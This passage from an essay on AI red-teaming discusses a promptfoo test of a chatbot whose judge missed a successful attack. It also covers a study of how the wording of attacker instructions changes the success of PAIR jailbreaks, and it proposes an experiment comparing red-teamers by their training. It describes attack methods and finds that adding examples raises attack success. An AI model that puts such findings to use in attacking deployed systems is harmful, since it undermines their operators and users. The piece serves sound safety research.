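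Promptfoo's judge passed the chatbot on 93.33% of the tests. The consultant then read the replies, found a successful attack that the judge had missed, and corrected the pass rate to 86.66%. The corrected pass rate fell to 73.3% with iterative refinement switched on.

The article does not give the number of tests, but these percentages match 13 and 11 passes out of 15, which is what three plugins would produce at promptfoo's default of five tests each. On that count, the search found four failures instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The consultant warns that the results are probabilistic, but a reader with statistical training would want to know the number of tests before deciding that the search had helped.

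A tester who read the code would also have found this flaw, because nothing checked the user's permissions before the chatbot fetched a document. Adding that check would fix it no matter how persuasive the next attacker model is.

### How much the operator's instructions matter

People using these tools can also affect the outcome through the instructions they write for the attacker model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A single attacker model then used PAIR with every version against five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

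Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Defining the harm seemed to lower the success rate, from 18.7% to 15.1%. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones. The kind of harm the instructions named mattered nearly as much as which model was under attack.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the others. Both came with the original five sets of instructions, so some other difference between those sets could have caused these results. The measured features of the instructions also explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

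Feffer and colleagues conclude that automation does not remove people from red teaming, because someone still chooses what the attacker model reads. This is fair, but it doesn't follow that the person needs training in security or machine learning. A novice who knew about the study could add some examples and perhaps gain several percentage points. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether security-trained or ML-trained people would write better instructions.

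### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people with different training the same tools and the same targets. The closest is a user study that Inie and colleagues summarise, in which 92 people from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. They mostly wrote their own prompts, though some had help from a model. People with no training in computing or language models succeeded, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. That knowledge is a third kind of expertise, which people can pick up from internet forums without studying machine learning or security.

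A direct test would recruit ML-trained practitioners, security-trained practitioners and people with neither background. Researchers would randomly assign participants to work by hand or with an automated tool, and everyone with the tool would have the same attacker model, query budget and time limit. Because researchers can't randomly assign people's professions, they would also ask about previous jailbreaking experience and compare people with similar amounts.

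The targets should differ in what they require of participants. One could be a chatbot with a secret, as in Crucible, so that volunteers would not have to extract anything dangerous. Another could be a model that the tool fails to break on its default settings, so that participants have to work out why. A third could be a complete product like NVISO's, where the important flaw is in the code around the model. Judges who did not know which group each participant was in would check the reported successes and count the false ones.

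The five views predict different results. If anyone can run these attacks, untrained people using the tool should do nearly as well as both professional groups on the first target. If attack search is a security technique, security-trained people should be better at fixing the failed search on the second target, while ML-trained people should lead if participants may train their own attacker models. If the strength of the attacker model matters most, giving everyone a stronger one should change the results more than participants' backgrounds do. If human security expertise is still needed, the security-trained group should do better than the others on the third target even when everyone has the best tool.

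The experiment would need many participants. If 50% of the people in one group and 65% of those in another broke a target, researchers would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes each person attacks one target. Fewer people would be needed if each attacked several.

Recruiting 500 people is feasible, since Crucible had more than 1,500 users. Its records included every attempt, and asking users about their training when they signed up would have supplied much of the missing information. The competitions that Nasr and colleagues and Dziemian and colleagues describe each attracted around 500 entrants, so their organisers could ask the same question in the next round.
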